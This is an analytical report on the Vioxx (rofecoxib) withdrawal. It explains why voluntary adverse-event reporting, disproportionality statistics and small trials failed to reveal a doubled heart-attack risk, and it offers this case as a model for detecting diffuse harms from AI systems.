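# Pharmacovigilance and the Vioxx Withdrawal as a Model for Detecting Diffuse AI Harms

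## What Vioxx was and why its harm left no visible accident

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a prescription painkiller that the American company Merck sold from May 1999, mostly to people with arthritis. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). The drug raised their risk of heart attack. Merck withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004, in what *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) called the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history.

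Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines in use. Vioxx caused a diffuse harm, meaning one spread thinly over many people, which is hard to detect because it shows up as a raised rate and not in any single case. AI systems could cause the same kind of harm, which is why this report examines a twenty-year-old drug scandal in some detail. For example, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might slightly raise the rate of an already common condition such as depression, and no individual case would show that the chatbot had caused it.

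Summaries of the affair often get its ending wrong. Alomar, Palaian and colleagues (2019), in *Pharmacovigilance in perspective*, include Vioxx among the withdrawals they credit to effective pharmacovigilance programs, although they also report that the drug stayed on sale until a three-year trial had run. *Etoricoxib and its hidden risks* states that the withdrawal followed "increased reports of myocardial infarction" (heart attack). That phrase could mean published findings, but most readers will think of doctors reporting cases. *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications* states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, withdrew the drug.

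According to the FDA's press release, Merck withdrew Vioxx voluntarily after the board monitoring a long-term study recommended stopping the study because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo. The study, APPROVe, was a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, and it was testing whether Vioxx prevented polyps in the large bowel. This trial, rather than reports of suspected side effects, led to the withdrawal. The pooled analysis now most often cited to show that the danger was evident by 2000 came out on 5 November 2004, five weeks after the withdrawal.

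### Two enzymes and a trade-off

Aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen and related painkillers work by blocking cyclooxygenase, or COX. This enzyme converts arachidonic acid, a fatty acid in cell membranes, into a substance from which the body makes several chemical messengers. Some of these produce pain and swelling, but others protect the stomach lining, which is why the older painkillers cause ulcers and bleeding. Another messenger, thromboxane, makes platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, stick together, while a messenger called prostacyclin keeps them apart and widens blood vessels.

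Evidence emerged in 1987 that there were probably two versions of the enzyme (Drazen, 2005, *COX-2 Inhibitors*). COX-1 is always active in most tissues, including the stomach lining and the platelets, while COX-2 appears mainly where there is inflammation. The older drugs block both. The idea behind Vioxx and its rival Celebrex (celecoxib) was that blocking only COX-2 would ease pain and leave the stomach protected. Kweder, then deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate that endoscopies done before approval had found significantly fewer stomach ulcers in patients taking Vioxx than in those taking ibuprofen. It was still unknown whether this meant fewer serious bleeds, and without clear evidence the makers could not advertise the advantage they had designed the drugs to have.

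But COX-2 also makes prostacyclin, while the thromboxane in platelets comes from COX-1. A drug that blocks only COX-2 therefore lowers prostacyclin but leaves thromboxane unchanged, which may shift the balance towards clotting. A clot that blocks an artery feeding the heart causes a heart attack.

Experts disagreed about how much this should have worried anyone in 1999. Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist at the University of Washington who testified at the same Senate hearing, thought it gave reasonable grounds to expect more heart attacks, and pointed out that Merck's scientists had known of the fall in prostacyclin by April 1998. Drazen wrote that when the first large trial reported, the science had not advanced far enough to make the effect clearly plausible. There was also a respectable argument that Vioxx might protect arteries, because it reduces inflammation, which contributes to the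 build-up of fatty deposits in them. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol set out both possibilities in August 2001 in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. They also considered blood pressure, since the upper reading had risen by an average of 4.6 mm Hg in trial patients on Vioxx and 1.0 mm Hg in those on naproxen.

*Widening the Prostacyclin Paradigm* describes an ongoing controversy over where in the body COX-2 makes prostacyclin, since isolated arteries do not seem to use COX-2 to make it unless they are badly inflamed. On balance, Psaty has the stronger argument about 1999, but only up to a point. The mechanism was a good reason to start counting heart attacks, but nobody could use it to predict how many there would be, or even to rule out a decrease.

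### From approval to withdrawal

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. Merck had already started a trial of about 8,000 patients, called VIGOR, to test whether the drug prevented stomach bleeds and other serious gut complications. Patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen. According to Grassley (2004), the senator who chaired the hearing, Merck completed the trial in March 2000 and gave the findings to the FDA that June. The FDA's outside advisers discussed them in February 2001.

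The label changed on 11 April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. The new text went into the "Precautions" section, and the FDA did not require a black-box warning, the most prominent kind.

Vioxx stayed on sale for almost two and a half more years. Langton and colleagues note that on 7 September 2004 Merck's Australian arm was still faxing doctors to reassure them about the drug's effects on the heart. On 27 September Merck asked the FDA for a meeting. It told officials the next day that it was withdrawing the drug, and announced the withdrawal publicly on 30 September.

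### What one doctor could see

Suppose a doctor has 50 patients on Vioxx. To judge whether they are having too many heart attacks, the doctor needs to know how many they would have had without the drug. That depends on the background rate, which is how often an outcome occurs among comparable people who are not exposed to the product. Mukherjee and colleagues took their background rate from the placebo groups of four aspirin trials, in which 0.52% of 23,407 people had a heart attack each year. That is 5.2 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, where a patient-year is one person followed for one year. At that rate, 50 patients would have about one heart attack among them every four years.

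If the drug doubles the risk, the relative risk, which is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate in the comparison group, is 2. That means 5.2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, so a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one extra case in a little under four years. Doubling is a fair assumption, since Psaty calculated that Vioxx would raise the number of heart attacks and strokes among 1,000 patients from 5 a year to 11.

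So over four years the doctor sees two heart attacks where there would have been one, and nobody could draw a conclusion from that. If heart attacks occur independently at these rates, about 28% of doctors with 50 patients on a harmless pill would see two or more in four years by chance, and about 12% of doctors with 50 patients on the harmful one would see none. The doctor also couldn't tell which of the two heart attacks the drug had caused. The clot looks the same either way, and an older patient with arthritis often has another possible cause, such as smoking or high blood pressure. Berman (2021) points out that when an event is this common, it is less obvious even to ask whether a particular drug was responsible.

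The 50,000 patients of 1,000 such doctors should have about 260 heart attacks a year. Chance would typically move that number by only 16 or so in either direction, whereas a doubled risk would raise it to 520. An increase that no single doctor could detect would therefore be clear in the total, provided that somebody collected the cases and knew how many to expect.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the expected total depends heavily on the comparator, meaning the treatment, product or non-use that the exposed group is compared with. Patients on Vioxx in VIGOR had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year. That is about 1.4 times the 0.52% rate in the aspirin trials' placebo groups, but about 5 times the 0.15% rate among the naproxen patients in VIGOR itself.

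Neither number is simply right. Mukherjee and colleagues warned that the VIGOR patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart attack, so some of the gap between 0.52% and 0.74% could be due to the disease. That would be confounding, which occurs when exposed and unexposed people differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Randomization within a trial deals with this by making the groups alike on average, but patients in ordinary medical practice aren't randomly assigned to drugs. In one study of everyday use that Psaty cited, 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease, and Kweder listed smoking, diabetes, high cholesterol and low-dose aspirin among the factors whose effects an investigator would have to separate from the drug's.

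The background rate also varies with the population. Psaty reported that naproxen users in the community had heart attacks at a rate of 1.16% a year, about eight times the rate in VIGOR, which had excluded patients with recent heart trouble. If a drug doubled that risk, a doctor with 50 such patients would see an extra heart attack about every 21 months, but would see ordinary ones just as often and could confuse the two.

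A signal is evidence of a possible link between a product and a harm that falls short of proof but is strong enough to call for investigation. Two heart attacks among 50 patients are not a signal. The FDA's medical officer had evidence that came closer before Vioxx was approved. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack or stroke, against 1 of 412 on placebo, a threefold difference in the rate. With only 13 events in all, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided more than one time in five. The officer wrote that it was impossible to be certain and that answering the question would take a larger database. That seems right, and the early studies could not have shown much more. Only about 750 patients had taken the two lower doses for more than a year. At the background rate of 0.52%, a group of that size would have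 about four heart attacks a year, or eight if a drug doubled the risk.

### No wreckage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on live television 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA was investigating within a day, and a presidential commission followed within a week. Finding the cause took months, but nobody needed a comparison group to know that something had gone wrong, because shuttles never or almost never break up on a normal launch and all the deaths happened at once in one place.

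Vioxx caused no such visible accident. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004), who worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety and had studied Vioxx there, asked senators to imagine his estimate of the drug's extra heart attacks as airliners, with two to four crashing every week for five years. The comparison overstates the harm somewhat, since most people survive a heart attack, and he told his listeners to set that difference aside. Counting only the 30 to 40% he thought had died gives roughly one airliner a week, which would still have grounded every fleet in the country within a month.

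Drugs can also cause visible disasters. Graham reminded the committee that in the 1930s elixir of sulfanilamide, made with antifreeze, killed about 100 children, and that Congress responded with the 1938 act that gave the FDA its basic powers over drug safety. He estimated that Vioxx injured roughly a thousand times as many people, but its injuries were harder to recognize. If the 5 extra cases per 1,000 patient-years had been sudden liver failure, which is otherwise very rare, the drug would have caused almost all the cases, and a doctor who saw even one would have had good reason to suspect the new pill.

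Drazen called this an "uncomfortable conundrum". The reporting systems of the time could detect an increase in a rare event such as liver failure much more easily than an increase in heart attacks or strokes, even though the common events do far more damage to public health. Graham had reasoned similarly after VIGOR. Because millions of people would take Vioxx and heart attacks were common, even a small increase in risk could mean tens of thousands of people hurt. He did not yet know how large the increase was, and he spent most of the next three years trying to measure it.

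## Why voluntary side-effect reports did not reveal the risk

Throughout the five years that doctors prescribed Vioxx, the FDA ran a system for detecting the side effects of drugs already on sale. The system depended on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients or companies send in when they suspect that a drug has caused a harm. The FDA received reports of heart attacks in Vioxx users, and by October 2000 there were enough of them to analyse, but the usual kind of analysis would not have found a warning sign.

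### From suspicion to database

Suppose a 66-year-old woman with arthritis has a heart attack four months after starting Vioxx. Her case reaches the FDA only if somebody connects the heart attack with the painkiller. The hospital doctors treating her heart may not know what she takes for her arthritis. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, add that doctors may be slow to blame a drug when the disease it treats also raises the risk, as rheumatoid arthritis does. Most of the Vioxx cases probably went unreported because nobody made this connection. Databases of AI incidents also depend on somebody connecting the harm with its cause.

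The FDA accepts reports of suspected side effects without proof that the drug caused them, according to FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting System*, and the European Medicines Agency wants reports even when the cause is unclear (EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026)). Doctors and patients mostly report by choice, while manufacturers must by law pass on what they learn. Each event gets a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, so that analysts can count similar cases together. The choice of term can determine whether a later search finds the case.

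FDA staff then look through the database for patterns. Since 2007 the law has also required the agency to publish a list of potential signals every quarter. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that the agency is still evaluating the drugs on the list. It may then do nothing, ask for more data, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured the share of side effects found in hospitals and general practices that went unreported. The median was 94%, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs. Doctors fail to report even severe, conspicuous reactions. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction, usually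 to a drug, in which the skin dies and peels away in sheets. A Canadian study of 674 cases over six years, cited in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, found that only 4% reached the national reporting program.

In Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann attributes underreporting to doctors' priorities rather than their workload. He thinks campaigns for more reporting fail because doctors care most about the patient in front of them, and a report does nothing for that patient. The 94% figure covers side effects that researchers had recognized as known, suspected or expected. The unreported share was almost certainly higher for heart attacks that nobody had thought to blame on a painkiller.

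### Twenty-six heart attacks

On 12 October 2000, Mukherjee and colleagues searched the FDA's database for US reports of clots and blocked arteries in people taking Vioxx or its rival Celebrex. They found 159 cases for Vioxx and 144 for Celebrex. They then removed cases without a documented event, second-hand reports without a confirmed diagnosis, and some strokes caused by bleeding. That left 99 cases for Vioxx, including 26 heart attacks, and 102 for Celebrex, including 37 heart attacks.

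The 26 reports cannot show on their own whether Vioxx was dangerous, because the database does not record total exposure (who used the drug, how much and for how long), which is the denominator of a harm rate. Mukherjee and colleagues put American prescriptions for the two drugs at more than 100 million in the year to July 2000. If each prescription lasted a month, that is over 8 million patient-years. At the background rate of 0.52% a year, users would have had about 43,000 heart attacks even if both drugs were harmless. The search produced 63 usable reports of heart attacks. The estimate is rough, but even if the true exposure was only a fifth as large, there were more than 100 heart attacks for every report.

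A count of 26 reports might be twice or half what a harmless drug would have attracted. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how many people took Vioxx, how many heart attacks to expect among them, and what share of those heart attacks people report. Sales figures help estimate the number of users, but nobody knew what share of heart attacks people reported, and that share could differ from one drug to the next.

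Disproportionality analysis is a way around the missing denominator. The analyst compares reports with other reports, to see whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports for one drug. Call the number of reports of the event for that drug *a*, and the number of its other reports *b*. For the comparison drugs, the same two numbers are *c* and *d*. With the October 2000 count, the table looks like this:

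| | Heart attack | Other clot or blockage | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | *a* = 26 | *b* = 73 | 99 |
| Celebrex | *c* = 37 | *d* = 65 | 102 |

The proportional reporting ratio, [*a*/(*a*+*b*)]/[*c*/(*c*+*d*)], is the event's share of one drug's reports divided by its share of the other drugs' reports. Heart attacks made up 26% of the reported Vioxx cases and 36% of the reported Celebrex cases, so the ratio is about 0.72. The related reporting odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, is 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.14.

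*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds that analysts usually apply. The proportional reporting ratio should be at least 2, with at least three reports and a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. For the reporting odds ratio, the whole confidence interval should lie above 1. Heart attacks on Vioxx fail both tests, with ratios below 1. Strokes come closer, with 43 cases for Vioxx and 31 for Celebrex, but their proportional reporting ratio is only 1.43 and their confidence interval just includes 1.

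The FDA had by then held the VIGOR results, with their fivefold difference in heart attacks, for four months.

This calculation is an illustration and has two weaknesses as a test of the whole method. First, it covers only reports of clots and blockages. If Vioxx raised the rates of heart attacks, strokes and other clots together, the share of heart attacks among those reports might not have changed. Second, it does not use the usual background for comparison, which is all reports for all drugs.

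Celebrex is also a poor comparator because it works in the same way as Vioxx. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated that patients on Celebrex in its large trial had heart attacks at a rate of 0.80% a year, against 0.74% for patients on Vioxx in VIGOR. Two drugs with similar rates should produce a ratio near 1, whether both are safe or both are dangerous. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the same problem with cancer drugs. A drug's damage to the heart may stand out against the whole database but disappear when the analyst compares the drug only with other cancer drugs, many of which also harm the heart.

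### Why doubling a common event is hard to detect

Under-reporting alone does not distort these ratios. If people report only 5% of the cases of every side effect of every drug, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratios stay the same. The reporting odds ratio, *ad*/*bc*, also stays the same if doctors report new drugs more often than old ones, or deaths more often than rashes, because each habit multiplies one number in the numerator and one in the denominator by the same factor.

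A reporting habit that applies only to one combination of drug and event does not cancel out. Cutroneo and colleagues note that people are more likely to report a combination they have already heard of. Doctors already knew that some other drugs were linked to heart trouble, but the Vioxx label did not warn them about heart attacks until April 2002. The extra reports about those other drugs raise *c*, which makes a drug with an unknown risk look safer, an effect called masking.

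Small counts are a separate problem. Suppose an analyst expects 0.1 reports of some event for a drug, based on the rest of the database, and one arrives. The ratio of observed to expected reports is 10, the same as if 100 reports had arrived when the analyst expected 10. But the single report could easily be a coincidence, and a database with thousands of drugs and thousands of events will contain many such coincidences.

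The FDA therefore uses a Bayesian method, which starts by assuming that most ratios are near 1 and moves away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. A simplified version adds 2 to both the observed and the expected number. The single report scores (1 + 2)/(0.1 + 2), or about 1.4, while the hundred reports score (100 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 8.5. The real method fits the amount of shrinkage toward 1 to the database, and this shrinkage can be extreme. In one of the FDA's illustrations, a single report with a raw ratio of 10,000 scores close to 1. The shrinkage almost vanishes once the counts are moderately large, according to Oracle's *MGPS computations*, a guide to software that runs the method.

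EB05 is the low end of the resulting estimate, with about a 5% chance that the true ratio is lower. Analysts commonly require an EB05 of at least 2 before treating a combination as a potential signal. In the simplified version, EB05 would be about 0.4 for the single report and 7.2 for the hundred reports.

This rule limits false alarms but works poorly for a drug like Vioxx. If a drug exactly doubled the rate of heart attacks and people reported them with perfect consistency, the ratio would settle at around 2. EB05 lies below the estimate, so it would rise towards 2 as reports accumulated but might never reach it. The looser test on the reporting odds ratio would eventually catch a doubling, but it would also flag many more harmless combinations, and someone would have to read the reports behind each one. Either test would readily detect a drug that multiplies the rate of a rare injury by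 50.

### The reports that came after the withdrawal

Patadia and colleagues applied the EB05 test to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which then held over nine million reports. They calculated the score for each quarter using only the reports received by then, and compared the results with a similar search of European health records. In VigiBase, EB05 for Vioxx and heart attacks first passed 2 in the last quarter of 2004, when it reached 2.94. Merck had already withdrawn the drug on the last day of the previous quarter.

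Reports increased sharply after the withdrawal. EB05 rose to 48.3 in the third quarter of 2006 and 48.5 in the second quarter of 2008, years after patients had stopped taking Vioxx. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks with Vioxx as the suspected cause, and 2,260 of them (93%) concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal.

The 93% is not very surprising, because hardly anyone could have a heart attack on Vioxx after it left the market. The timing of the reports is more informative. These heart attacks happened while the drug was on sale, but most went unreported until the news was out. Patadia and colleagues conclude that publicity drove the increase. They suggest that some doctors felt vindicated or obliged to report once regulators had confirmed the risk, and they wonder whether lawyers encouraged patients to come forward.

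This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or litigation rather than by more harm. It can also affect other drugs. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that caused severe muscle breakdown, people reported the same injury more often for other statins. Cutroneo and colleagues say that recent studies have found stimulated reporting less of a problem for signal detection than experts once feared. Vioxx is an extreme case, but it shows how far reporting rates can differ from the actual risk. An EB05 of 48 suggests that people were reporting heart attacks for Vioxx at least 48 times as often as expected from the rest of the database. VIGOR had found about a fivefold difference from naproxen, and much of the evidence on Vioxx suggests a smaller one.

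Payment could have a similar effect. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan to reimburse doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The physician Jake Scott objects, in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, that this will increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries increase. He does not object to making reports easier to file, but he worries that doctors would be paid for naming a cause that nobody then checks. The surge of Vioxx reports after 2004 suggests that he is right to expect the number of recorded injuries to rise.

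The VigiBase results from before the withdrawal are less reliable. Patadia and colleagues found no report of a heart attack on Vioxx until the last quarter of 2003. Three years earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues had counted 26 such reports in the United States alone, which sends its reports to VigiBase. Slow transfer might explain a gap of some months, but it is unlikely to explain three years.

The search terms are a likelier explanation. Patadia and colleagues list three: "acute myocardial infarction", "ECG signs of myocardial ischemia" and "silent myocardial infarction". They do not list plain "myocardial infarction", the term that Mukherjee and colleagues used. If the published list is complete, the search missed every case coded only as "myocardial infarction".

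The finding that reports began in late 2003 is therefore almost certainly wrong, and the date when EB05 passed 2 may be wrong too. Adding the missing term would increase the number of reports for Vioxx and for every other drug, so EB05 could have crossed the threshold earlier, later or at about the same time. Patadia and colleagues also caution that other report databases might give different results. The surge after the withdrawal is much harder to dismiss, because even under the narrower terms, VigiBase went from almost no reports to more than two thousand when almost nobody was taking the drug.

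### What the reports are good at

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, often for morning sickness, caused thousands of babies to be born with missing or severely shortened limbs. Such births are otherwise extremely rare, so a doctor who delivered two or three of these babies within a few months had good reason to ask what the mothers had taken. IntuitionLabs' *The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Explained* traces the FDA's formal program for collecting reports, which began around 1961 or 1962, to this disaster, so the program grew out of a kind of harm that a single doctor could recognize.

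Voluntary reporting still works well for harms of that kind. In July 1999, two months after Vioxx went on sale, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded into itself and become blocked after they received RotaShield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. The CDC treated the reports as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and recommended postponing further doses while researchers compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. The comparison confirmed the risk, and the vaccine came off the market. Scott likens such a system to a smoke detector, which is a fair description provided that someone investigates the reports.

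A few reports can be enough to link a drug to a reaction that is otherwise very rare. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* gives the background risk of toxic epidermal necrolysis as 0.00012%, or roughly one person in a million. If a million people take a new drug and three cases are reported, that is already more than the total expected without the drug, and any unreported cases would only strengthen the suspicion. Three reports of heart attacks among the same million people would tell us nothing, because about 5,200 of them would have a heart attack within a year anyway. The usual minimum of three reports comes from work on very rare reactions like toxic epidermal necrolysis, and according to the same paper, coincidental reports become more likely as the background risk rises.

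A side effect does not strictly have to be rare to stand out in these reports, however. The FDA says that searching its reports helped it evaluate a link between drugs for Parkinson's disease and compulsive gambling, which has a background risk of about 1.1%, higher than the yearly risk of a heart attack in the aspirin trials. The link was probably easier to notice because gambling is such an unexpected effect of a pill. A patient who had never gambled, started after a new prescription and stopped when the dose came down would have good reason to suspect the drug. Few people report gambling as a side effect of other drugs, so *c* is small and the ratio can become large quickly. A heart attack in an older patient gives less reason to suspect the drug, because it is a single event that stopping the drug does not reverse, and heart attacks are reported more often with other drugs.

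Cutroneo and colleagues similarly recommend spontaneous reports for rare events that are usually caused by drugs, and health records for events with a high background rate, such as cardiovascular events.

### A faster database with the same reports

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, or AEMS, to replace seven databases that together processed about 6 million reports a year. The FDA now publishes reports in close to real time instead of quarterly, and anyone can search and chart them on a public website. The launch covered drugs, vaccines and cosmetics, and the FDA planned to add medical devices, food and tobacco by the end of May. The agency expects to save about $120 million over five years.

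These are useful improvements, particularly for researchers who used to download and clean the quarterly files themselves. They let more people see the reports sooner, but the reports still come from the same people for the same reasons. The law firm Morgan Lewis told its clients in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that companies' duties to submit reports had not changed.

In *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, Lakhan (2026) found 32.8 million drug reports on launch day, 38.5% of which did not give the patient's age. That is a serious gap for anyone studying heart attacks, because the risk rises steeply with age and an analyst without patients' ages cannot tell how many heart attacks to expect. The most-reported product was Humira, an arthritis drug, with over 660,000 reports. Lakhan warns against reading such totals as a measure of danger,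 since they also reflect how many people take a drug and how long it has been on sale.

The new website still lacks the denominator needed to calculate event rates. Visitors must first acknowledge a notice that the data alone "cannot be used to establish event rates" or to compare rates between products (quoted in Fiscus, 2026, *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). The FDA also states that the system contains duplicates and that the information in the reports is unverified. Fiscus, the chief medical officer of an association of immunization managers, expects easier access to bring more claims of vaccine injury, with or without evidence that vaccines caused the injuries. Morgan Lewis expects plaintiffs' lawyers to run their own analyses. If those analyses make the news, they could prompt more reports.

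Publishing reports faster also cannot help when companies send them late or incomplete. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a November 2026 study that found at least 12,000 harmful events missing from the count because the FDA had let some manufacturers send incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information.

AEMS would have made little difference in the Vioxx case. With daily updates, Mukherjee and colleagues could have had their figures a few weeks or months sooner, but they would still have found 26 heart attacks for Vioxx and 37 for Celebrex, with no way of knowing how many to expect.

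## What the randomized trials showed, singly and pooled

Unlike the FDA's reports, a randomized trial shows how many heart attacks to expect, because patients are assigned at random to the drug or a comparison group. It also counts heart attacks whether or not anyone suspects the drug. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than the comparison group in two large trials, one finished in 2000 and the other in 2004. In the first trial, the comparison drug might have prevented heart attacks rather than Vioxx causing them, and experts were still arguing about this when the second result arrived.

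### How many people a trial needs

Most trials are too small to detect a modest rise in an uncommon event. Suppose investigators give a drug to one group for a year and a placebo to another group of the same size. Call the share of the placebo group who have a heart attack *p*₁, and the share of the drug group *p*₂. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

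The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm, meaning a statistically significant difference in a trial of a harmless drug, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the trial's power at 80%, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the drug has the effect the investigators assumed. The term in square brackets measures how much the counts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the investigators hope to see.

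At the background rate of 0.52% a year, *p*₁ is 0.0052, and a drug that doubles the risk makes *p*₂ 0.0104. The formula gives about 4,500 people per group, with about 23 heart attacks on placebo and 47 on the drug. If the drug raises the risk by only 20%, the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ is a fifth as large, and its square is a twenty-fifth. The trial then needs about 82,500 people per group to distinguish 515 heart attacks on the drug from 429 on placebo.

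| Yearly background rate | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (naproxen patients in VIGOR) | 15,700 | 287,000 |
| 0.52% (placebo groups in the aspirin trials) | 4,500 | 82,500 |
| 1.16% (naproxen users in the community) | 2,000 | 36,700 |

A high background rate therefore helps a trial, although it makes voluntary reports nearly useless. Most of the Vioxx trials, however, enrolled few people with heart disease. Excluding such people protects them from a new drug's unknown risks, but investigators then need about eight times as many participants to detect the same relative risk.

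By June 2003 Merck's pooled trials covered a little over 32,000 patients, according to *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which the company prepared for the FDA's outside advisers after the withdrawal. Even a single year-long trial of all these patients would have been far too small to detect a 20% rise reliably.

### VIGOR and the missing placebo group

Merck designed the VIGOR trial to count ulcers and bleeds. Between January and July 1999, investigators in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and randomly assigned half to a standard dose of naproxen and half to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use. The median follow-up was nine months. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that patients on Vioxx had about half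 the rate of ulcers, bleeds and other upper-gut events, 2.1 per 100 patient-years compared with 4.5 on naproxen.

The investigators also sent possible heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events to outside experts, who did not know which drug each patient had taken. Merck wanted these judgments for a later pooled analysis, and the trial's design did not include analyzing them separately. The experts reviewed 98 cases and confirmed serious events in 45 patients on Vioxx and 20 on naproxen, though Merck later counted 19 on naproxen. Mukherjee and colleagues give the relative risk as 2.38 (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00).

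Each group in VIGOR contributed about 2,700 patient-years. At the 0.52% background rate, a trial of that size has only about a 58% chance of detecting a doubling of heart attacks. VIGOR gave a clear result because heart attacks were about five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen. Most of the excess was in heart attacks that patients survived. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. It lists 5 and 4 deaths from coronary disease, so the trial would have looked reassuring to anyone who compared only deaths.

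The rates suggest a poor balance of benefit and harm for a drug sold mainly on its safety. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, those on Vioxx had about 8 fewer perforations, obstructions and severe bleeds than those on naproxen, but about 9 more serious clotting events.

Bombardier and colleagues suggested that a small group of patients might explain the difference in heart attacks. About 4% of participants had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for low-dose aspirin, which the trial did not allow, and they had 38% of the heart attacks. Among the other participants, the difference was not significant. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at the larger set of clotting events and found that, among patients with no such need for aspirin, the relative risk was lower than in the whole trial but still elevated, at 1.89 (1.03 to 3.45).

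VIGOR compared Vioxx with another active drug, naproxen, because doctors could not reasonably leave people with painful rheumatoid arthritis on a placebo for a year. Without a placebo group, the relative risk of 2.38 could mean that Vioxx multiplied the risk of clotting events by 2.38 and naproxen did nothing. It could equally mean that naproxen prevented 58% of these events and Vioxx did nothing, or that both drugs contributed. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that heart attacks were less common on naproxen and gave the relative risk as 0.2, a fivefold difference with Vioxx as the baseline. The journal's editors later said that the paper contained inaccurate data (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, *Expression of Concern*, 2005).

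### Could naproxen have protected the heart?

Naproxen could plausibly prevent heart attacks, because it blocks COX-1 in platelets, which is how aspirin prevents them. Mukherjee and colleagues cite laboratory results in which naproxen suppressed platelet clumping by 93%, low-dose aspirin by 92%, ibuprofen by about 80% and diclofenac by about 40%. Merck added in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* that only naproxen maintained nearly complete suppression between doses. It also cited a trial of flurbiprofen, another painkiller that strongly suppresses platelets, in 464 patients who had just been treated for a heart attack. Over the next six months, patients on flurbiprofen had 71% fewer heart attacks than those on placebo.

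Merck's best evidence came from two placebo-controlled trials of whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease in elderly people, whose age put them at higher risk of heart attacks. By September 2000 the relative risk of a serious clotting event in these trials was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.35. In the final data, from 2003, it was 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53). Both intervals exclude a doubling of risk. Because these patients took 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose, the results could not rule out a danger at 50 mg, but they were a respectable reason to doubt that Vioxx was the whole explanation.

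If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks. Aspirin prevents only about a quarter to a third. The flurbiprofen result was larger than aspirin's, but it came from one small trial in people at exceptional risk.

*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen and heart attacks. Naproxen users had 0.86 times the risk of the comparison groups (0.75 to 0.99), and Merck-funded studies tended to show more protection than the others. If 0.86 is right, naproxen explains very little of the gap in VIGOR, because multiplying the relative risk of 2.38 by 0.86 still leaves about 2.05 for Vioxx.

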